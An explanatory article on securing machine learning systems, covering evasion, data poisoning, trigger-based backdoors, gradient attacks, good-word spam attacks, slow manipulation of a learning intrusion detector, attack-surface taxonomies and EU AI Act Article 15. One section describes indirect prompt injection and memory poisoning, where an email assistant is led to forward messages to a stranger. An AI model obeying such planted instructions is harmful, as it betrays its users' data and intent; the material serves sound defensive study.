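# Securing machine learning systems against threats from outside the training and deployment environments

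## How machine learning systems are built, used and attacked

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, a programmer collects messages that people have marked as spam or not spam and runs a procedure that derives a rule from them, instead of writing the rules by hand. The result is a *model*, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called *parameters*, that takes an input and returns an answer. Such models sort email, flag malware, match faces and help drive cars. Language models, which write text, can also operate other software.

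Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit this dependence on data, and of defences against them. Machine learning systems are vulnerable to ordinary break-ins, but also to some attacks that have no counterpart in conventional software. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an attacker altering training data to change the model. Many such attacks begin in the outside world, meaning everything that neither the trainer nor the deployer of the model directly controls, such as roads, web pages, data sellers and public libraries of models.

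*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains much of the field's vocabulary. A draft successor with the same title (Hamin, 2026) sorts attacks under the same headings, such as the stage of the life cycle and the attacker's goals and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on "agentic" systems, which take actions, and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

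### From photographs to brakes

Herpig follows one simple system from start to finish: a model in a car that recognises stop signs and signals the brakes. The company that builds it takes photographs of traffic signs or buys them from a vendor. People, often with help from software, label each photograph "stop sign" or "no stop sign". A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so the company ends up with a long table in which each row contains one photograph's numbers and its label.

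Next comes training. The computer starts with more or less arbitrary parameters, measures how wrong the model's answers are, and works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. The list of these slopes is the *gradient*. The computer moves every parameter a little in the helpful direction and repeats this many times. In symbols, it is looking for

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

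where $x_i$ is one of the $n$ photographs, $y_i$ is its label, $\theta$ is a setting of all the parameters, and $J$ is the error on that photograph with those parameters. The result, $\hat{\theta}$, is the setting with the lowest average error on the training data.

Everything in that formula comes from the company's own collection, and it has no term for a person who picks the next photograph to cause a mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a large enough neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) can in principle represent a function that resists such a person. Standard training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

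The company then tests the model on photographs it kept out of training and, if the error is low enough, installs it in cars. On the road, a camera turns the scene into numbers and the model turns the numbers into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the car's software signals the brakes. A speed sensor sends the car's speed back to the software so that it can adjust the braking and stop the car in the right place.

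Large commercial systems have more machinery around these steps. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) uses Uber's and Google's platforms as its reference. In systems like these, software checks fresh data for anomalies before training, and engineers try each new model on a small portion of live data. The operator monitors performance and retrains often, because the old data gradually stops matching current conditions. Herpig notes that other models are rarely or never retrained. Frequent retraining creates a security risk because it brings in new data that someone may have tampered with, but a model that is never retrained keeps any flaws it had when it was deployed.

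### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

A *threat model* is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For the car, one threat model is that a vandal wants cars to run a junction, knows nothing about the software and can put stickers on the sign. Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow, whom Herpig quotes, wrote in 2016 that developers had built most machine learning with "a very weak threat model, in which there is no opponent", which is also the assumption behind the training formula.

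It helps to distinguish an attacker's knowledge from their access. Bitton and colleagues list eleven kinds of access, from control of the whole production pipeline to "sensor data access", which can mean only being able to alter an object in front of a camera. The vandal has only sensor data access.

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals, as when an engineer copies the model file out of a car and reads every parameter. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has no such knowledge, and can perhaps only hold up signs and watch whether the car brakes. Many real cases fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the strongest possible attacker. White-box attacks can still be realistic, because anyone who can buy a product that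 contains the model may be able to take the product apart.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. *Evasion* means changing an input so that a deployed model misclassifies or misses it, as when a sticker on a stop sign makes the recogniser report a speed limit. *Poisoning* means changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, someone at the photograph vendor could relabel a few thousand stop signs as "no stop sign", and every car with the resulting model would brake less reliably at stop signs.

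A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose the person at the vendor adds a small yellow square to some of the stop signs and mislabels only those. The model then works normally until somebody puts a yellow square on a real sign. This attacker has to act twice, once on the training data and once on the live input. But the model will pass an ordinary accuracy test, because the test photographs contain no yellow squares.

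### How small changes add up

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In the best-known kind, the attacker changes an ordinary input too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013, according to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups independently found an effective way to produce them using gradients, for neural networks as well as simpler models.

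The mechanism is easiest to see in a *linear classifier*, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. The example below has three features and invented numbers, and it outputs "stop sign" if the total is above 2.8.

| Feature (0 to 1) | Weight | Original value | Adds to score | Altered value | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
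| Match to an octagon | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Blueness | −3 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | 3.6 | | 2.6 |

The attacker lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each feature that has a negative weight by 0.1. Any one of these changes leaves the score at 3.2 or higher, and any two leave it at 2.9 or higher, so the decision stays the same. All three together lower the score to 2.6, which changes the answer to "no stop sign". Only this one of the eight ways to move three features up or down by 0.1 changes the decision, which is why a classifier can cope well with random dirt but badly with an attacker who chooses the changes.

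The effect gets much worse with more features. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, if each of $n$ features moves by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction and the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. In the example, that is 0.1 × 3.33 × 3, or 1. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers. If the weights average 0.01 in size and the attacker shifts each number by only 0.01, the score still moves by 3.

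They tried this on a real linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary test digits wrong. After they shifted the pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it got 99% wrong. The shift is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

A neural network has no single list of weights to read the harmful direction from, so the attacker uses the gradient. Training holds the photographs fixed and moves the parameters to lower the error. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and moves the photograph to raise it:

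$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The term $\nabla_x J$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope shows whether raising that number would raise the error. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. Adding $\eta$ to the image gives the adversarial example. The calculation takes little compute because it uses the same software that computes gradients for training. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, a step of 0.007 changed the answer for a photograph. That step is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. Later, stronger methods take many small steps instead of one.

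Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Later evidence has weakened that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network is linear in the region around an input. The paper found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear pieces of the function, and that the function bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The three-feature example is therefore exact for linear classifiers but only a rough guide to neural networks, although the attack works on both. Another explanation attributes the vulnerability to the features that models rely on.

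### Measuring an attack, and attacking a model unseen

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions, and it depends heavily on those conditions. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' white-box tests, again with a step of 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits but under 1% of clean ones. When they trained the same kind of network on both altered and clean digits, the share of altered digits misclassified fell to 17.9%.

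A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient, but can send the model many slightly different inputs and infer the harmful direction from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build their own model, called a *surrogate model*, and use it to design attacks on the one they cannot inspect. For instance, the vandal could train a sign recogniser on public photographs. *Transfer* occurs when an attack designed on one model also works on another, for example if the pattern that fools the vandal's recogniser also fools the car.

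The digit experiments also tested whether altered digits designed to fool one network would fool another. Those designed on the ordinary network fooled the specially trained one 19.6% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 40.9%. Oddly, attacking the specially trained network directly succeeded slightly less often, 17.9% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge could also have used the digits designed on the ordinary network, so 17.9% was the result of one particular attack and cannot have been the worst case.

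This is why testers use an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. If the car's software blurs each camera frame to wash out small changes, an adaptive attacker designs a pattern that survives blurring. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless somebody has tried hard to raise it.

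### How a language model differs

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge amount of material, much of it from the internet. They then adjust it with smaller sets of model answers and human judgements. The training formula above still describes the first stage, with $J$ as the prediction error, and it does not account for an opponent.

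Some attacks on image models also work on text models, with changes. Text is made of discrete characters, so an attacker who wants to alter it slightly has to replace whole characters or words while preserving the meaning. Images are easier to alter slightly because pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts, and a text model that also accepts images can be attacked through their pixels as well.

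The systems differ more in their outputs. A false input can at worst make the stop-sign recogniser produce the wrong one of two labels, and the car's engineers decided in advance what each label would trigger. An *agent* is a language model that reads outside material and acts through tools such as a browser or email. Software around the model reads its output, runs the tool specified there, and includes the result in the next input. The damage from a bad output therefore depends on what the tools can do.

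The biggest difference is how the input arrives. An application's developer writes standing instructions for the model, the user adds a request, and the software may add a web page or document that the request concerns. The model receives all this as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it.

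An attacker can therefore place instructions in outside material for a model to read and obey, which is called *indirect prompt injection*. For example, an assistant that summarises email might open a message containing an instruction to forward other messages to a stranger, and follow it. Such an attack can work without a gradient or a surrogate model. The attacker needs to write an instruction that the model will follow and put it where the model will read it.

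## Dividing the attack surface into training, deployment and the outside world

The *attack surface* of a machine learning system is the set of points where an attacker can affect it or extract something from it. In the stop-sign example, these include the photographs on a vendor's server, the model file and the brakes. In a study published with the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in October 2019, Herpig divides these points into three groups according to who legitimately controls them.

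The *training environment* consists of the systems in which engineers build the model, and the *deployment environment* consists of the systems in which the finished model runs. The defender has legitimate control over both. Everything else is the *outside world*. Defenders can set up security measures only in places they control, so Herpig considers attacks in the outside world harder to detect and defend against, though this claim needs its own evidence.

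If the company trains its stop-sign recogniser on a rented cloud server, the server is part of the training environment even though the company doesn't own it, because the company controls the model on it. Herpig adds that the company may have less choice of security measures there than on its own computers. Photographs that the company has ordered from a vendor are part of the outside world while they are on the vendor's computers, because the company has no say over who can edit them there.

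Applied strictly, this test would place nearly all of a defender's hardware and software in the outside world, because it comes from somebody else. Herpig avoids this by assuming that hardware and general-purpose software arrive uncompromised. He isn't entirely consistent, because he also mentions malicious programming libraries as a way into the training environment.

### The stages in each part

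The training environment has three stages: data acquisition, the stored training data, and the *classifier*, which is Herpig's word for the model while engineers are still working on it.

Data acquisition borders the outside world, because the data usually comes from there. An attacker can change the data, add to it or delete some of it. In one of Herpig's examples, a police force collects photographs of criminals to train a face recogniser, and an attacker deletes the photographs of everyone with blue eyes, so the finished system might let blue-eyed criminals pass. Attackers may also want the data itself. In February 2019 a security researcher found that SenseNets, a Chinese company that supplied face recognition to the police, had left a database on about 2.5 million people open to anyone.

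Once the data is in the company's own storage, the company can decide how to protect it, but Herpig warns that this control doesn't necessarily make the data more secure. An attacker who breaks in at this point can even have an advantage over one who tampers with the photographs at the vendor, because the company may already have finished its quality checks. An intruder who reaches the classifier can plant a backdoor, or copy its design and use it to prepare a white-box attack.

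The deployment environment has four stages: online learning, input processing, the model itself and output. In *online learning*, a model keeps learning from the data it receives after installation. This stage is on the border with the outside world because much of that data can come from outside. Input processing turns signals from the world into numbers, as a camera does. Output is whatever happens as a result of the model's answer. It is on the border if it acts on the physical world, as brakes do, but an alarm sent to a colleague on the same network stays inside the deployment environment. An attacker at the output stage can block the output or falsify the feedback from it. For example, a brake that no longer works could send back a signal that the car is slowing down.

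Two stages, the input and the pre-trained model, are entirely in the outside world. The input might be a road sign or an email. Somebody else has trained the model and made it available, and anyone with access can alter it and share it again.

Few systems have all these stages. A model that learns only after installation has no earlier training data to poison, as in the second of Herpig's two scenarios.

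### Two systems, stage by stage

The first scenario is the stop-sign recogniser, which company A builds and installs in cars. In the second, company B develops a detector of malicious network traffic and company C runs it on its own network. The detector learns what is normal by monitoring the network, without labelled examples. It learns, for instance, that 80% of the computers are on before 9 a.m. on weekdays and that half of them visit a popular news site between 1 and 2 p.m. One Saturday at 4 a.m., every computer comes on at almost the same time and starts sending large amounts of data to the internet. The detector flags this as highly unusual and texts the security staff.

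The table shows what an attacker could do at each stage. Herpig names most of these attacks, and the others follow from his descriptions of the stages.

| Stage | Part | Stop-sign recogniser | Network detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Outside world | Put a sticker on a real sign | Send unusual traffic from the internet |
| Pre-trained model | Outside world | Tamper with a model that company A obtains from others | Not used |
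| Data acquisition | Border | Alter photographs at the vendor | Not used |
| Stored training data | Training | Break into company A and change photographs or labels | Not used |
| Classifier | Training | Plant a backdoor | Break into company B and study the design for weaknesses |
| Online learning | Border | Not used | Repeat unusual activity until the detector accepts it as normal |
| Input processing | Deployment | Tamper with a car's camera | Tamper with the traffic sensors |
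| Model | Deployment | Alter the copy in one car | Alter or disable the installed detector |
| Output | Border | Disable the brakes or falsify the speed reading | Knock out the system that sends the text messages |

An attack's place in the three-part division doesn't determine how much damage it does. A sticker on a sign affects only the cars that pass it, and a hijacked camera affects one car. Altered photographs at the vendor can affect every car that runs the model, even though the vendor's computers and the sign are both in the outside world.

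The attack on online learning works because the detector compares new activity with a baseline that the attacker can influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company C has 100 computers and that two of them are normally on at 4 a.m. on a Saturday. The detector sounds an alarm if the number of computers that are on, $x$, is more than 10 above its baseline, $b$. After each Saturday without an alarm, it moves the baseline a fifth of the way towards the number it has just seen:

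$$b_{\text{new}} = b + 0.2\,(x - b)$$

If all 100 computers come on in the first week, the count is 98 above the baseline and the alarm sounds. A patient attacker instead turns on exactly 10 more than the baseline each week. This never sets off the alarm, and it raises the baseline by 0.2 × 10, or 2, each week. After 44 weeks the baseline is 90, and all 100 computers can come on without anyone getting a text message. A detector that learns faster adapts better to real changes in the office's habits but is easier to mislead. If it moved the baseline halfway to the new count each week, the attack would take 18 weeks.

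It isn't obvious which part of the attack surface this attacker is in. To switch on company C's computers, they probably already need some network access, which puts them in the deployment environment. But if the detector also learns from incoming internet traffic, an attacker can influence that part of the baseline from anywhere. Herpig allows for both cases, depending on how the system is set up.

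### Other ways to divide the same attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models by whether they happen at the training stage or the deployment stage, with no separate category for the outside world. They also classify attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Five of the six capabilities they list are control of the training data, control of the model, control of the inputs at deployment, control of the source code, and the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, an attacker might upload doctored photographs to a public website, from which company A downloads them and labels them honestly.

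A list of capabilities shows what each attack depends on. The yellow-square backdoor needs two, so a defender can stop it by reliably removing either one. On Herpig's map, the two halves of this attack appear in different places with nothing connecting them.

The list leaves out the attacker's position. A vandal with a sticker and an employee who secretly edits the camera's images both control the inputs. Company A can dismiss the employee and restrict access to the software, but it can't guard every sign. Vassilev and colleagues also leave conventional break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so their own taxonomy doesn't cover an attack that stops company C's text messages, even though such an attack defeats the detector completely.

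MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate purpose, such as reconnaissance, initial access or exfiltration (getting stolen data out). This helps defenders follow one attacker through several steps. An attacker might study company B's design, get into company C's network, spend most of a year shifting the baseline and then steal the data. A defender who recognises an early step can guess what may come next. However, the tactic alone isn't enough to identify which firm could have stopped each step.

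McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security research group, divide the attack surface by component. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, they identify nine components of a generic system, from "raw data in the world" to outputs, and describe 78 risks. Their top ten includes the slow manipulation of a system that is still learning, which they consider both subtle and reasonably easy to carry out.

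Many of their risks involve no attacker. They repeat a rumour that Google Translate's translations once ended up on web pages that Google then used to train it. In Herpig's terms, the output crossed into the outside world and came back through data acquisition. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such flaws because they are unintentional.

McGraw and colleagues also treat evaluation as a component, which Herpig's map lacks. This gap matters because an attacker who can change both the training and test photographs could make a damaged model look accurate. The weakness of dividing by component is that "inputs" is a single box, whether the input is a sign on a public road or a file the company made itself.

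Of the four divisions, Herpig's most directly addresses what a defender can do about attacks from outside, because it is the only one that starts from control. It also works least well when control is shared.

### Where control is hard to assign

Suppose company A doesn't train a recogniser, and its software instead sends each camera image to a model on another firm's servers. Company A can't inspect the model's parameters or decide how the other firm protects them. Herpig discusses services like this under the outside world, as a kind of pre-trained model. By his own definition they don't belong there, because the firm that runs the service has legitimate control over the model. Defining the environments separately for each company resolves the contradiction, since the model is then in the service firm's deployment environment and in company A's outside world.

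A rented training server is similar in that company A also uses somebody else's computer, but there it can open and change the model. Herpig points out that a customer of such a service hands over several security problems without necessarily getting a safer model. For instance, the model may still leak information through its response times, and the customer's data now goes to another company.

The hijacked camera is easier to classify. An attacker who takes over the camera in company A's car has actual but not legitimate control of it, so the camera is still in the deployment environment. Without the word "legitimate" in the definition, every successful break-in would move part of the system into the outside world. The distinction also matters in practice, because company A could have designed the camera to reject unauthorised software but had no comparable option with the sign. If the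 attacker instead shines a bright light at the camera from the pavement, the attack is in the outside world. The model receives a bad image either way, and company A may not be able to tell from the image which attack occurred.

Language models raise a problem that the 2019 stages don't quite cover. Some agents have a *memory*, a store of notes that the software saves during one task and adds to the model's input in later ones. If an agent reads a web page and saves a note about it, the note is on the deployer's server, but a stranger may in effect have written it. An instruction on the page can then affect many tasks instead of one. The closest of Herpig's stages is online learning, since outside material changes how the system behaves from then on. But the model's parameters stay the same, so checking the model for changes wouldn't reveal the problem.

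An uploaded file is input from the outside world if the person who wrote it neither trains nor deploys the model. For example, a job applicant might upload a CV to a website that uses a model to sort applications. The applicant is a legitimate user of the website, but the CV is still outside input, even after it is stored on the employer's server.

Outsiders control the content of a road sign, the memory and the CV, but of the three they control only the road sign's location. The defender controls where the memory and the CV are stored, which is a much better position because the defender can scan the file, delete the note or limit what the model may do after reading it. Storing the content there still doesn't make it trustworthy, just as copying training data onto a company's own server doesn't make the data clean.

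### When the trainer and the deployer are different firms

Herpig's definition counts anything that either firm controls as inside. In the second scenario, this makes company B's offices part of the training environment, even though company C, which depends on the detector, has no control over them. Herpig observes that whoever runs a model may know nothing about the security of its training. For company C, a break-in at company B can leave a hidden flaw in something it bought, much as tampered photographs can for company A. Company B, in turn, may know nothing about the deployment environment and may never learn that company C's computers have started coming on at 4 a.m.

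The outside world can mean what no defender controls, or what one particular defender doesn't control, and the second is always at least as large. The first definition is better for asking whether anybody could have prevented an attack, and the second is better for deciding what a firm should check before it relies on a model. In the Saturday attack, company B could limit how fast the baseline moves and company C could find out who is switching on the computers. Together they could act against the attack, but each may assume that the other is watching.

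Cars complicate this further. Herpig treats the car as the deployment environment, but after the sale the owner has the hardware while the manufacturer may still control the software through updates. The deployer may therefore be the owner when the question is about the camera, and the manufacturer when it is about the model.

### What EU law requires of providers

The EU's AI Act avoids some of this difficulty by assigning duties to named roles. The main duties fall on the *provider*, roughly the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance.

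The article then lists the attacks that providers must address "where appropriate": manipulation of the training data, manipulation of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and the exploitation of model flaws. The required measures include prevention, detection and response. The article doesn't exempt attacks that begin outside the provider's control, so it covers attacks such as tampering with photographs at a vendor and putting stickers on a sign. But the measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, and the article sets no maximum attack success rate.

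The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is slightly awkward for uploaded files, because a job applicant is authorised to upload a CV. It makes more sense to read "unauthorised" as meaning that the applicant has no authority to manipulate the ranking, so a CV with hidden instructions for the model would count as an attack.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs, and Article 15 of the Act makes a similar distinction. Snow on a stop sign would come under its paragraph on errors and faults, and a sticker under its paragraph on attackers. For systems that continue to learn, the paragraph on errors also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs become future inputs. That describes the Google Translate rumour well, but the Saturday attack fits better under the paragraph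 on attackers.

High-risk systems include software that sorts CVs, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and safety components in critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Neither of Herpig's scenarios fits easily. Cars belong to a group of regulated products that are for most purposes not directly subject to the Act, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), although laws for those sectors will incorporate matching requirements "in due course". The same regulation narrows the term "safety component" to systems intended to protect the health and safety of people or property, so a traffic detector on an ordinary office network would probably not qualify.

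As of early December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the CV sorter, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 regulation, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

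One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Some providers will have another route through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

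## Learned biases and how attackers exploit them

A spam filter trained on ordinary mail learns that some words, such as those people use to arrange meetings, appear mostly in legitimate messages. But a spammer can use the same words, and the message is still spam. The filter has a *learned bias*, which means it relies on a feature that predicted the correct answer in training but that an attacker can change without changing the correct answer.

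An attacker can't exploit a feature that the model ignores, or one that they can't alter without giving up their aim. For example, if a malware detector looks for code that encrypts the victim's files, a ransomware developer can't evade it by deleting that code, because ransomware doesn't work without it.

### What the term leaves out

In public debate about AI, "bias" usually means unfair treatment of a group of people. This kind of bias can also make a model easy to fool. For example, a CV sorter that favours applicants who list a sport offered mainly by expensive schools is unfair to everyone else, and anybody can exploit it by adding the sport to their CV. But many learned biases have nothing to do with groups of people, and a model can be unfair because of features that nobody can fake.

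A backdoor works in much the same way as a learned bias. In the poisoned photographs, the yellow square predicts "no stop sign", so training gives it weight like any other predictive feature. An attacker put that pattern into the data, whereas a learned bias comes from patterns that were already there. Retraining on a clean copy of the data would remove the backdoor but not the learned bias.

A software bug is a mistake in the code. If company A's programmers type the braking threshold as 28 instead of 2.8, the car never brakes, and correcting one line fixes it. A learned bias can arise even when every line is correct, because the training procedure found a predictive feature, as it was supposed to.

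A gap in the training data is the hardest case to separate. In a second version of Herpig's story about the blue-eyed criminals, an attacker who has seen the data notices that it contains no blue-eyed people, though nobody deleted any photographs, and guesses that the finished system won't flag them.

Whether that guess is right depends on the rest of the data. Suppose the recogniser is a linear classifier that separates criminals from other people, and one of its features is 1 for blue eyes and 0 otherwise. If nobody in the training photographs has blue eyes, this feature is always 0 during training. Training changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so this weight stays at its arbitrary starting value, leaving a gap in which the model's treatment of blue-eyed people is a matter of luck.

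If the photographs of other people do include blue eyes, blue eyes perfectly predict innocence in the training data, because none of the criminals have them. Training therefore weights blue eyes towards innocence, and a criminal could exploit this learned bias by wearing blue contact lenses. Herpig's remark that the model would conclude that blue-eyed people are innocent applies only to this second case.

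### Good words in spam

Suppose a spam filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks any message that scores 0 or more. Suppose an advertisement for pills scores +3.0, and certain common, innocent words each add −0.6. Adding five of these words brings the score to 0, which the filter still blocks. A sixth brings it to −0.6, so the filter accepts the message even though it contains the advertisement.

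In a *naive Bayes* filter, a common type, the weight of a word is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$w = \ln \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

A word that appears in 5.5% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail gets a weight of ln 0.55, or about −0.6, which is weak evidence that a message is legitimate. The original score of +3.0 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 that the message is spam, but adding six such words lowers the probability to about 35%. The filter is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, even though one spammer chose all six for the same reason.

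In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a *maximum entropy* filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights all together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

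Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers already padded their mail this way and the filters had learned to recognise it. Adding common English words helped, but it usually took more than a thousand of them. Without access to the filter, the best approach was to add words that are much more common in ordinary writing than in spam. An attacker could also send the filter test messages to see which ones it blocked. The table gives the best results for each approach, with the number of test messages in brackets.

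| Approach | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test messages, any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test messages, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, so an ordinary accuracy test would have favoured it. But it was easier to beat for an attacker who could send test messages, and nine words could defeat it. Its strongest innocent word had almost five times the effect of the naive Bayes filter's strongest. A model can become more accurate by relying heavily on its best clues, but an attacker who finds those clues can exploit that reliance.

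Lowd and Meek found that retraining the filters on recent mail, including the doctored spam, restored almost all of the lost performance. But they tested the retrained filters against the same word lists, and a real spammer could look for new words. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filter owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### Texture against shape

A spam filter's weights are easy to read, but finding out which features matter in an image model takes an experiment. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard design for image recognition, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks sorted the pictures into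 16 categories. The human participants saw each picture for only 0.3 seconds, and their instructions were neutral about shape and texture.

The images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one with the matching shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. A cat with elephant skin is still a cat, so relying on texture fits the definition of a learned bias, although the experiment did not involve an attack.

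Texture alone is often enough to classify an ordinary photograph. A modified network that was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an animal's shape, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. The same kind of network, trained on the repainted pictures, classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under most kinds of image distortion, though not blurring. The bias toward texture therefore came largely from the data, not from the network's design.

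In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to tests that force a choice between two conflicting cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how well models and people performed without it. By this measure, the networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts, and newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance substantially. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

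Removing a cue shows how much a model relies on it, while putting cues in conflict shows which one the model follows. An attacker can often add a misleading cue while leaving the accurate ones in place, as the spammer does, so the conflict test is closer to an attack. But if Burgert and colleagues are right, "texture bias" is a poor description of image models in general, and a defender would have to test each model to learn what it relies on.

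### Features too faint to notice

People can see texture, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models also rely on predictive patterns that people don't notice, and that this reliance explains many adversarial examples.

They define a feature $f$ as a function that turns an input $x$ into a number. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

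$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho, \quad \text{with } \rho > 0$$

It is *robust* if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the most harmful change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$, such as all changes too small to see:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma, \quad \text{with } \gamma > 0$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stop-sign recogniser has two features, each either +1 or −1, and that half the photographs show stop signs. Score a feature +1 when it agrees with the label and −1 when it doesn't. An octagonal outline agrees in 90% of photographs, so its average score is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. A faint pattern in the pixels agrees in 95%, so its average is 0.9. Standard training favours the faint pattern because it is the better predictor. But an attacker limited to tiny changes can make the pattern disagree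 with the label in every photograph, which lowers its average to −1, while the outline is unaffected and stays at 0.8.

Ilyas and colleagues call useful features that fail the second test *non-robust*. A model that relies on one has a narrow kind of learned bias. The general definition is wider because it allows an attacker's change to be any size, as long as the true answer stays the same. For example, adding a hundred words to a spam message is a large change, but the message is still spam.

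To show that such features exist, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph very slightly until an ordinary model gave it a different label, then recorded that wrong label as the correct one. A picture that looks like a dog might be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole training set appears mislabelled. They trained a new model on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

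The slight alterations must have contained information that also helps with real photographs, because the new model did far better than the 10% expected from guessing. It got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random. In a harder version, every class got the label of one particular other class, so anything visible in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer, and the new model still got 43.7% right. Normal training gave 95.3%.

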